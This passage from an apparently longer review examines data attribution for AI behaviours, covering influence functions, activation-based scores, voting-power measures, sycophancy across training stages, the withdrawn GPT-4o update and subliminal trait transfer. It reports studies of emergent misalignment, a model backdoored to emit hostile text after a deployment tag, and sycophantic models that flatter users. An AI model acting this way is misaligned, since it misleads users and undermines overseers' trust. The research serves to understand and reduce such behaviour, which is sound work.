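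When the team retrained Olmo on data filtered with another model's scores, the difference in effect between removing the most and the least influential examples was usually smaller than with Olmo's own scores. Models from the same family did not agree noticeably more than models from different families. A developer therefore cannot rely on a small, cheap model to find the examples that matter most for a large one, although its scores would usually still help.

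### Measuring influence on a trait

An influence function usually starts from particular answers, so it can favour training examples that share their wording or subject. *Concept Influence* instead starts from a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. If **v** is that direction and a(x) is the model's activation on a prompt x, the behaviour measure in the influence formula becomes

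f(θ) = **v** · a(x).

The rest of the calculation is unchanged. The paper also derives two cheaper scores that need no gradients. Projection difference is

**v** · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y is the response in the training example and y′ is the response that the model would have given before fine-tuning. A large value means that the example pushes the model towards the trait. The vector filter drops the second term and uses only **v** · a(x, y). Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

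Tests of these scores used four fine-tuning sets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The vector filter did well on opinions and medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like evil answers.

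Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on the whole set. With insecure code, the full set gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and a selected subset gave a score about ten times as high. But half of each full set was benign, and selecting the top examples removed most of the benign ones. That could have raised the score even if all the harmful examples were equally potent, which weakens the evidence for unequal influence. The results of Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem because all their examples were harmful.

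For sycophancy, Concept Influence and projection difference both outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets in Qwen. Projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets. The researchers suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5%, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions again did worst. None of the four datasets was designed to teach sycophancy, so these results concern sycophancy as a side effect of other bad data.

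The paper also tests a real dataset of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8, so useful examples can evidently be as redundant as harmful ones.

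### Do gradients find the right examples?

Activation-based methods and language-model judges often outperform gradient-based methods when a training set mixes harmful and benign data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. In the table below, a probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

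| Method of removal | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

EK-FAC left fewer risky examples in the training set than the method based on changes in activations, but the resulting model was twice as misaligned. The number of harmful examples therefore does not determine how misaligned a model becomes, and EK-FAC seems to have missed some of the more potent ones. Each model gave about 800 answers, so EK-FAC's small advantage over random removal could be due to chance.

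Epifano tested whether gradient scores could predict how removing a group of 685 training examples would change the probability of 71 misaligned answers. The training data mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with as many ordinary conversations. The summed scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects on the ten groups used to develop the method, but −0.05 on 20 new random groups.

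The test behind that result was hard to pass. As in other tests on random subsets, the groups contained similar amounts of bad advice, so training noise could easily hide the differences between their effects. Even the correct labels, which identify every bad example, reached a correlation of only 0.04. By contrast, six of the ten development groups were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, which made their effects much easier to predict. The 71 answers were also a narrow sample of misalignment, since 67 of them answered the same question about gender roles.

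Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. During preference training, Olmo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. For example, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request also asked for no more than 50 words.

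In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri represented this change as a direction in the model's activations. They found the direction by averaging the difference in activations between compliant and refusing responses over 150 prompts. They then calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each of 378,000 training comparisons, and ranked the comparisons by how closely it matched this direction. Removing the top 30,000 reduced harmful responses by 63%, more than a gradient method or a language-model judge achieved, but both did better for the smallest removals.

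Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing every comparison that involved any of four of them reduced the behaviour by 84%. This probably removed far more data than removing the top 30,000 comparisons, which were only 8% of the total. If all 20 models had contributed equally, filtering out the four would have removed over a third of the comparisons.

### From personas to web documents

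A common explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model learns representations of villainous or manipulative characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace these representations to the kind of text they came from.

Researchers fine-tuned four models on harmful and harmless versions of the same data. They then compared the models' internal features using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components that are easier to interpret. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions), sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful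 fine-tuning. The researchers also ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated such features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and cynical opinion pieces.

Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after the team cleaned them up and added a suitable prompt to each. The team then had a language model write new prompt-response pairs based on the documents, and fine-tuning on those pairs did cause it. The next table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B, with 1,000 pairs and the same learning rate in each case.

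| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected documents, cleaned up | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New pairs based on selected documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New pairs based on random documents | 4.0% | below 10% |

Both the content and the form of the data seem to matter. Pairs based on random documents caused much less misalignment, even though they had the right form. The selected documents had the right content but mostly made the model incoherent. Vetter and colleagues cannot say whether these documents lacked the style of a direct answer or some other feature of text written by a language model.

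The 4.6% may overstate the misalignment that human-written text causes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a grader labelled 2% of the answers from a model trained on harmless human-written code as misaligned, and 8% were incoherent. Both rates fell when GPT-4o lightly reworded the responses in four datasets. The paper does not rule out that more clearly malicious human writing could cause emergent misalignment.

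This kind of attribution is much weaker than a prediction about retraining. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the team searched a substitute collection whose documents the models may never have seen. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it. When the team fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features, the relevant feature became stronger in 21 cases. Such documents can therefore strengthen an existing feature, but only changing the pretraining data could show where the feature came from.

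### Correcting examples instead of removing them

Removing training examples can fail to change a behaviour even when a method has found relevant ones. Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that Olmo 3 7B showed after supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of 25,000 documents that a method ranked highest. This generally worked no better than removing documents at random, except for refusals of harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained language about feelings being valid, yet removing 10% of the documents did not reduce that behaviour.

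Most of the behaviours also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model on only coding problems. They suspect that the model had learned to act as an assistant earlier in training, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings out the whole character. In voting terms, nearly every document would then be a yes vote and the quota would be very low, so no selection of 10% could be decisive.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) found a similar problem when they tried to change how often models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for each of four models. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was no more reliable than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples, but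 not the prompts, shifted the behaviour strongly in the intended direction and worked better than rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment on Olmo 2 7B, this time studying refusals of harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on one safety test, where higher is safer. The influential examples in this table are those predicted to promote refusal, based on their scores.

| Change to the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
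|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite them to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite them to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the influential examples should have weakened refusal most, but deleting random ones weakened it slightly more. Rewriting the influential examples to discourage refusal halved the score. Rewriting them to encourage refusal made the model refuse many more harmless requests on another test.

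The voting framework explains why deleting examples and rewriting them can have such different effects. Deletion may only remove yes votes beyond those needed to produce the behaviour, whereas a rewritten example counts as a vote against it. A simple voting game can't distinguish deleted examples from rewritten ones, because it treats all examples outside the coalition alike.

Epifano compared how deleting and correcting the same randomly chosen examples of bad medical advice affected emergent misalignment. Each figure is the average misalignment rate over three training runs.

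| Share of bad examples changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Part of the difference arises because every model trained for the same number of steps, so after deletion the model trained on each remaining example more often. Deleting half the bad examples therefore reduced its total exposure to bad advice by only a third. But exposure cannot explain the whole difference, because deleting half the bad examples left the model with less exposure to bad advice than correcting a quarter of them did, and the model was still more misaligned.

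Two other comparisons help explain why correction works. Rewording 10% of the bad answers without correcting them gave a rate of 29.6%, so new wording alone did not help. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to different medical questions gave 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and correction. Good examples therefore counteract bad ones even when they answer different questions, although they may work better when they answer the same questions.

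Preference data gave a similar result at the largest scale tested. Goodfire reduced harmful responses by 63% when it removed the top 30,000 comparisons, and by 78% when it instead swapped the preferred and rejected responses in them, with a small loss in mathematical ability. An attribution score that predicts the effect of deleting an example is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of correcting it.

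### Attribution of deception

There is very little evidence about which training examples make a model deceptive. The closest experiment is a small one in *Concept Influence*. The researchers fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model, originally trained on simple stories, to behave normally until it saw a deployment tag and then produce hostile text. They compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and ranked training examples by their influence on the new ones. The best set of features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where random ranking would score 0.5 because half the examples were planted.

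The method did not require knowing the trigger in advance, which would be valuable in a real investigation. But the researchers did not retrain without the examples they found, so the result shows only that the method can identify planted data. The behaviour was also a backdoor, and the hostile text did not mislead anyone.

Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features related to deception, but they graded answers for misalignment in general, which does not distinguish deception from error. A model trained on bad medical advice says many false things, and it may or may not have the accurate answer available. Sycophancy is the behaviour in these studies closest to deception, but a flattering answer can also be an honest mistake.

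A proper test would need a behaviour score that makes this distinction. Researchers could ask a model the same factual questions with and without a reason to mislead the user, and measure how often it answers correctly without that reason but not with it. They could then use that rate as v(S), rank the training examples, and retrain without the highest-ranked group. None of these studies ran this test.

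## Datasets as voting blocs, and the sources of sycophancy

Developers buy, license and filter much of their training data by the dataset, so examples from one source usually enter or leave the training set together, like a bloc of voters. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, define a bloc as a group of voters who always vote as one. When a bloc forms, a single new voter replaces its members, and if votes have weights, the new voter's weight is the sum of theirs. They discuss only voters, but the same arithmetic applies to datasets.

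### Merging examples into a bloc

Suppose one contractor supplied A, B and C in the five-example game, and the developer has to accept or reject all three together. The bloc's three votes are enough to make the model sycophantic, and removing it leaves only D and E, which are too few. The bloc is therefore pivotal in the full training set, although A, B and C each had a leave-one-out effect of 0. D and E no longer make a difference to any training set the developer could build, because the model becomes sycophantic if and only if the bloc is included.

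Other groupings of the same five replies give other results:

| Units the developer can include or leave out | Banzhaf values | Pivotal in the full set |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.375 each | none |
| AB, C, D, E | AB 0.75, the others 0.25 each | none |
| AB, CD, E | 0.5 each | none |
| ABC, D, E | ABC 1, the others 0 | ABC |

E is the same reply in every row and the model learns from the same data, yet E's Banzhaf value ranges from 0 to 0.5. A dataset's score therefore means little without a list of the other units in the calculation.

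When two voters merge into a bloc, the bloc's Banzhaf value is exactly the sum of their separate values, as Felsenthal and Machover note. A and B have 0.375 each and 0.75 together. The rule does not extend to three voters, because the first merger can change the third voter's value. Merging A and B lowers C's value from 0.375 to 0.25, so adding C brings the bloc's value to 1, whereas the three original values add up to 1.125.

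A bloc can also have more power than the sum of its members. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) give the example of three voters who must all agree. Each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, but as a bloc they decide every vote and have a value of 1. Merging voters removes the cases in which they would have voted against each other. If they were often pivotal in those cases, the bloc has less power than the sum. Under unanimity, each voter was pivotal only when the others voted yes, so merging them loses no power. Abizadeh and Vetta conclude that a reasonable measure should make a bloc at least as powerful as its most powerful member, but can make it more or less powerful than the sum of its members.

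A developer also cannot calculate the influence of individual examples from a dataset's Banzhaf value, because the dataset's influence cannot be divided among its examples. Dividing the ABC bloc's value by three gives 0.33, which is neither the value of A as a separate unit nor the effect of removing A from the contractor's data.

The best unit of attribution depends on what the developer can do. A developer deciding whether to renew a contract needs to know the effect of removing all of that contractor's data. If the developer has a filter that can separate good replies from bad ones, smaller units are useful, because a dataset can contain flattering and honest replies whose effects cancel out. Starting with whole datasets takes less compute, since leaving out each of ten datasets in turn requires only ten retrained models per random seed.

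### Why a normalised score can fall as influence rises

Voting theorists have collected paradoxes in which a measure of power moves in the wrong direction. In one from Felsenthal and Machover, a motion needs 11 votes. One voter has six, another has five, and five more have one each. The largest voter's relative Banzhaf index, its share of all voters' total Banzhaf value, is 11/23. When that voter acquires one of the single votes, its index falls to 17/36.

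In a training set, this could be 16 flattering replies from seven suppliers, of which any 11 make the model sycophantic. The largest supplier takes over one of the small ones. The unnormalised values explain what happens:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's Banzhaf value | 33/64 | 34/64 |
| Second supplier's | 31/64 | 30/64 |
| Each remaining small supplier's | 1/64 | 2/64 |
| Total | 69/64 | 72/64 |
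| Largest supplier's share of the total | 47.8% | 47.2% |

The largest supplier becomes more influential, but the four remaining small suppliers each become twice as influential. Before the takeover, a small supplier was pivotal only if the training set included the largest supplier and all four other small ones but not the second supplier. Afterwards, only three other small ones need to be included. Total influence rises by a larger proportion than the largest supplier's influence, so the largest supplier's share falls.

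Abizadeh and Vetta call such a transfer a donation, and they require that it not lower the recipient's score under any measure of power. The same example also shows the bloc paradox, in which a voter's score falls after it takes over another voter completely. Unnormalised Banzhaf values avoid both problems here. So does the recipient's Shapley value, which rises from 0.524 to 0.533 even though the voters' Shapley values always add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover say that, of the measures they know of a voter's expected share of a prize, only the Shapley–Shubik index never displays the bloc paradox.

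Passing these tests is fairly weak evidence that a measure is good. In *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) seriously doubt that most of these tests do much to separate good measures from bad ones.

A drop in a dataset's share of a model's sycophancy from 47.8% to 47.2% would look like progress, even though the dataset's influence had grown. Unless the developer has a payment to divide, they would do better to report how much removing the dataset changes the behaviour.

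### Quarrels and redundant examples

In voting theory, two voters quarrel when they stop cooperating effectively. The political scientist Steven Brams concluded in 1975 that a quarrel could increase both voters' scores on the Shapley–Shubik and relative Banzhaf indices. Brams thought this revealed something true about power, but Brian Barry called the conclusion "manifestly absurd". Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*, think Barry's criticism is misplaced. A quarrel can harm the two voters but harm others who relied on their cooperation even more, so the quarrellers' relative shares can rise, though a rise in an absolute measure would be harder to justify.

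Abizadeh and Vetta model a quarrel between two voters in one of two ways. Either the two vote together less often, or they vote together as often as before but achieve less by it. Both have rough counterparts in training data. A filter that removes duplicates will rarely let two near-copies into the same training set. If both do get in, they are redundant, which matches what Abizadeh and Vetta call a weak quarrel on the yes side.

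Suppose A and B in the five-example game are near-copies that count as one reply when both are present. Their Banzhaf values fall from 0.375 to 0.1875 each, while the values of C, D and E rise to 0.4375. This redundancy never increases what either copy adds to any training set, so it cannot raise the copies' Banzhaf values, Shapley values or leave-one-out effects. It can raise their normalised scores if other examples lose more than they do.

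Abizadeh and Vetta prove that a weak quarrel never raises a quarreller's Banzhaf or Shapley score if it affects yes and no votes in the same way. A quarrel between no votes has no obvious counterpart in training, since examples outside the training set have no effect. Abizadeh and Vetta also show that no measure can guarantee that quarrels never raise a quarreller's score if a quarrel can make a winning coalition lose by gaining a member. This may happen in training when two examples give contradictory answers to the same prompt and teach less together than either would alone. A higher score after such a quarrel need not be a fault in the measure.

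### Copying and splitting data

Suppliers can also submit extra copies of their data or deliver it under several names, which is the reverse of merging. This matters for proposed data markets that would pay suppliers according to their Shapley values.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that a supplier who submits one extra copy of its data can increase its total Shapley value, while its total Banzhaf value stays the same. The result assumes that data has diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing to a training set that already contains the original.

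The Shapley value averages contributions over random orders of the data, and only the first copy in each order contributes anything. With more copies, the first tends to come earlier, when there is less other data and each addition is worth more. The Banzhaf value averages over all coalitions, and a copy contributes only to those that contain none of the other copies. With two copies, this is half of all coalitions, so each copy has half the original value and the total is unchanged. With m copies, the total is m/2<sup>m−1</sup> times the original value, which shrinks as m grows beyond two.

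Suppose two suppliers each have a document that is enough by itself to teach a model some skill, and one of them starts submitting copies:

| Copies from the first supplier | Its total Shapley value | Its total Banzhaf value | Its share of all Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.156 | 83% |

The last column shows that copies also reduce the rival's Banzhaf value. A company that switches to Banzhaf values to prevent copying therefore restores the incentive to copy if it rescales the values to fit a fixed budget.

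A supplier can also gain credit by splitting its data into complementary parts. Suppose a skill requires data from two suppliers, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one supplier divides its data into two necessary parts and submits them under different names, there are now three interchangeable identities with 1/3 each, and that supplier's total rises to 2/3. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) uses this kind of split to prove that no method can both give every submitted identity its exact Shapley value and ensure that false names never increase a supplier's total. This holds even if the only possible scores are 0 and 1. With Banzhaf values, the supplier in this example gains nothing, because its two identities get 1/4 each and its total stays at 1/2.

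Treating each name as a separate player causes this difficulty, because suppliers can split their data across as many names as they choose. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this splitting a shell company attack and propose a value for groups of examples that resists it. Adding up the Shapley values of individual examples would also resist splitting, since regrouping the same examples leaves the sum unchanged, but a supplier could still raise its total by copying examples. There are also other ways to inflate a score. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that when training is distributed across several participants, one participant could substantially increase its attribution score without reducing the shared model's accuracy.

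All of this work assumes that suppliers want high scores. A supplier who expects to be blamed for a misaligned model wants a low one, which reverses some of the incentives. In the table above, submitting five copies cuts the supplier's total Banzhaf value by more than two-thirds. A single extra copy reduces any document's leave-one-out effect to 0 if the copy is a perfect substitute. The contractor who supplied A, B and C could deliver them through three companies, and none of the companies would be pivotal. An auditor therefore needs to find out who controls each source before calculating anything.

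Copies may matter more in real training than Han and colleagues assume. Paulo and colleagues found that a few dozen of the most influential examples of bad advice caused much more misalignment when the model trained on them repeatedly. An extra copy can evidently have some of the effect of a new example, so it is partly a new vote rather than just the same vote under another name.

### Which stage of training makes models sycophantic?

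Researchers have gone further in comparing whole datasets and stages of training for sycophancy than for any other disposition. They usually attribute sycophancy to preference training. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that it was widespread in commercial assistants, and that people and preference models often preferred well-written sycophantic responses. Many later papers repeated this explanation without testing how sycophantic models were before preference training.

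Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each major training stage. They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model agrees with a user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether a model giving personal advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

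The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage. After preference training, Olmo and Tülu had a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check.

| Benchmark | Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
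| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after fine-tuning came from Olmo's final stage, which added 11.7 points on the Perez benchmark without using human preferences.

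The evidence that fine-tuning increases sycophancy is strongest on ELEPHANT, where it raised scores by 27 to 35 points. On SycEval, all three models were less sycophantic after fine-tuning than after pretraining, but SmolLM3's score had fallen to 24.5% during an intermediate stage before fine-tuning raised it to 53.4%. The pretraining scores are less reliable because models at that stage often produced malformed answers. Yang and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, but they relied on language models to judge both coherence and sycophancy.

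If each stage is a bloc, these results measure what each bloc adds in one order. A checkpoint from before preference training shows the model without the later stages, so the results are good evidence that skipping preference training would have left most of the sycophancy in place. They do not show that cleaning up the fine-tuning data would have removed it, because if either stage is enough to make a model sycophantic, the first will appear responsible and the second will appear to add nothing. Yang and colleagues could test this by removing flattery from the fine-tuning data, then applying the usual preference training.

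### Scoring datasets by internal representations

Yang and colleagues also looked for the datasets responsible. As in *Concept Influence*, they represented sycophancy as a direction in each model's activations. Their direction was the average difference in activations between agreeing and disagreeing with the user on 450 opinion questions. They scored each training example by how far it moved the activations in this direction, relative to the average example.

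| Model | Pretraining text | Fine-tuning data | Preference data | Ratio of fine-tuning to preference examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| Olmo 3 | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | −0.034 | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

The scores can be compared within a row but not between models. The pretraining figure for Tülu comes from substitute text because the pretraining data of the Llama model it is built on is not public.

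Per example, fine-tuning data had the same sycophancy score as preference data for SmolLM3, a lower score for Olmo and a higher one for Tülu. But there was far more fine-tuning data, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

A weakness of exposure is that it is additive. Multiplying an average score by the number of examples assumes that the thousandth flattering reply matters as much as the first, although redundant examples add less and less. Exposure also treats a preference comparison like any other text, although the difference between the two responses is what matters. In all three models, the preferred responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so preference training did push towards sycophancy to some extent.

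There is some evidence that the direction itself affects behaviour. When Yang and colleagues artificially strengthened it, a language-model judge's average rating of sycophancy on 20 prompts rose from 23 to 49.5 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu. For Olmo it rose only from 27.2 to 28, which could easily be chance. But text can activate the direction without having helped to create it, as with the persona features that Vetter and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues say that their scores do not establish causation.

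The scores may partly reflect a cheerful tone rather than sycophancy, since the highest-scoring datasets often contained descriptions of personas, named individuals and words such as "pleased" and "glad". Removing these datasets as a bloc and retraining would show whether they contribute to sycophancy. *Concept Influence* ran this kind of test with similar scores on small fine-tuning sets, but nobody has reported one for the complete training of these three models.

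Human preferences may also have influenced the fine-tuning data, because stronger models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of it. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. As a preliminary check, they scored a dataset of human preferences, and it scored lower than both the fine-tuning and the preference data for every model. The finding of Sharma and colleagues that people often prefer flattery is compatible with the new results, because people's preferences could have shaped the stronger models, whose answers then trained these smaller ones to flatter during fine-tuning.

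### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term user feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI's usual practice was to test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate the result. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that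 the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several training changes could together make a model sycophantic even if none would do so alone. Suppose the main reward penalises a flattering answer by 10 points, and each of three changes favours it by 4. The net penalty is 6 points with one change and 2 with two. With all three, the flattering answer gains 2 points, so training encourages it. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem, because the three are complementary. Removing any one from the combined update would restore the net penalty. If the outcome is scored as 1 when training encourages flattery and 0 when it doesn't, each change therefore has a leave-one-out effect of 1.

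The units here are changes to training, not training examples. A new reward signal changes what the model learns from every response it generates, so no list of examples could fully represent it. In the notation used for datasets, the new signal changes both the function v and the set S.

It is also uncertain whether the changes were complementary. Before release, OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other tests and early users' reactions were positive. Changes that looked beneficial separately may therefore have each made the model more sycophantic, and their effects may have just added up. Training eight models, one for each combination of the three named changes, would distinguish these explanations, though using several random seeds would require more models. OpenAI's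 account reports no such experiment.

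## How training order, starting model and framing change an example's effect

In voting theory, a vote's context is how everyone else votes. A training example's context also includes when the model sees it, what the model has already learned, and which prompt comes with the response. Two training runs on the same examples can therefore produce different behaviour, and v(S) cannot represent this difference if it depends only on the set S.

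### The order of training

The Shapley value averages over orders of the examples, but it uses each order only to determine which coalition an example joins, not to represent the order of training. A model is trained on its data in one particular order. To represent that order, v would have to depend on sequences of examples, not just sets. The five-example game has 32 possible training sets but 326 possible sequences, counting every order of every subset.

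Influence functions also ignore order, because they use only the final model. Two copies of an example get the same score wherever they occur, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. They instead estimate the effect of deleting an example z from the one step s at which the model saw it, with the data at every other step unchanged. For stochastic gradient descent, the resulting change in the loss on a test text is approximately

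η<sub>s</sub> ∇ℓ(θ<sub>T</sub>, test)<sup>T</sup> [(I − η<sub>T−1</sub>H<sub>T−1</sub>) … (I − η<sub>s+1</sub>H<sub>s+1</sub>)] ∇ℓ(θ<sub>s</sub>, z),

where θ<sub>T</sub> is the final model, η<sub>k</sub> is the learning rate at step k, and H<sub>k</sub> is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The product in square brackets shows how much of the example's effect survives later training. Later examples that resemble z shrink the effect most, because they teach the model the same thing.

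If each new copy of an example reduces the effect of every earlier copy by 10%, and a model trains on eleven copies in a row, the first has about 35% of the effect of the last. The copies are redundant, but they are not interchangeable as they would be in a voting game. The latest copy has the largest effect, whereas the earlier throw was the cause when Suzy and Billy threw rocks at a bottle.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, these estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining, while influence functions barely did. Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a 410-million-parameter language model. After adjusting for the learning rate, they found that data had a very large influence briefly at the start, little for a long stretch, and gradually more towards the end. Selecting data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost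 as well as doing so throughout. These results concern general prediction loss, and the formula does not cover the Adam optimiser. Order can also matter for a particular behaviour, since clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor if it comes after the poisoned examples.

### Influence that changes sign

An example can also help a model learn something at one point in training and hinder it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show this in a small network that learns the features of plants and animals. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" helps it predict the features of a sparrow, because both are animals. Later, "dog" makes those predictions worse, because the network is now learning how mammals differ from birds. Retraining without "dog"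 gave the same pattern. When the team removed an example only briefly, the effect was largest if they did so when its estimated influence peaked.

Their theory explains why influence can peak when a model learns a new distinction. They measure the influence between two examples by how the losses on both vary together across slightly different versions of the model. Suppose a fraction π of those versions have learned the distinction and the rest have not. The covariance of the two losses then includes the term

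π(1 − π) d<sub>i</sub> d<sub>j</sub>,

where d<sub>i</sub> and d<sub>j</sub> are the differences that learning the distinction makes to the average loss on each example. This term is largest when π is 0.5, and about 25 times smaller when π is 0.99.

Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but soon it made those predictions worse. The influence of text that repeats an earlier pattern on other such text grew from about step 128, peaked at around step 30,000 and then declined. A separate small model learned to continue repeated patterns faster when they were given more weight just as that learning began than when they were given it earlier.

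These sign changes are a problem for methods such as TracIn that add up an example's effects over training, because an example that helps early and hinders later can have a total close to zero. That total may be a fair estimate of the example's net effect on the final model, but it doesn't show how the example affected what the model learned during training. All of this evidence concerns object features and the structure of text, so it is unknown whether examples' effects also change sign for sycophancy or deception.

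The measured effect of a group of examples also depends on when in training it is measured. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. They retrained Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters, removing or repeating at most 10% of the examples from the period when these heads form. The heads formed later when the most influential examples were removed and earlier when they were repeated, while removing or repeating random examples had no such effect. But the heads eventually reached similar levels either way. The same group of examples thus has a large effect partway through training and almost none by the end, because the rest of the data is enough to produce the heads.

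### Traits passed on through numbers

The effect of the starting model is clearest in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that shows no sign of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded incorrectly formatted outputs and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

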